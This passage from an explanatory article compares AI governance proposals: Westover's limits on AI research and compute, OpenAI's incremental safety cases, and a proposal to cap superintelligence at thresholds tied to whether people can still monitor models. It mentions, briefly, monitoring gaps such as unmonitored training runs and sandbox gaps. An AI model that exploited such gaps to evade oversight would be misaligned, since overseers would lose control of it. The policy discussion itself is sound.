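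Westover would instead limit AI research directly, for example by forbidding companies to use models for AI research until six months after they were made, or by restricting research compute to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would improve security and alignment, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban until that science could guide them. These limits don't require anyone to judge each model, but they slow both safe and dangerous work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers limits on inputs such as compute fairly easy to game and recommends combining them in sequence with safety gates and speed limits.

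### OpenAI's reply and the remaining disagreement

OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal to build towards, despite their present weaknesses. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its policy paper from October, sets out its reasoning most clearly. The paper recommends agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow, so that waiting for perfect safeguards does not prevent the adoption of good ones.

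Auditors can't develop a mature science without practice, and even a weak safety case can reveal an unmonitored training run or a gap in a sandbox. Some of the people who doubt that current methods could support a strong case also think alignment research is supposed to provide the missing knowledge. But if companies practice on their most dangerous models, early mistakes could be irreversible.

OpenAI cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. Westover cites the same attack as sufficient evidence that developing AI at maximum speed is unsafe, and wants restrictions to begin before anyone has a mature way to assess risk. Westover expects audits to fail and would slow research until the science is good enough to assess risk. OpenAI expects audits to improve and would meanwhile continue development under safeguards that it keeps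 strengthening.

Better predictions would settle only part of this disagreement. They would help auditors, but the objections about theft and late braking remain even with Westover's magic box, which predicts harm perfectly. The disagreement is also narrower in practice than the titles suggest. Lifland, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models even though the science is weak, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

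OpenAI moved closer to a precautionary default on the same day Westover's post appeared. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In principle, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply.
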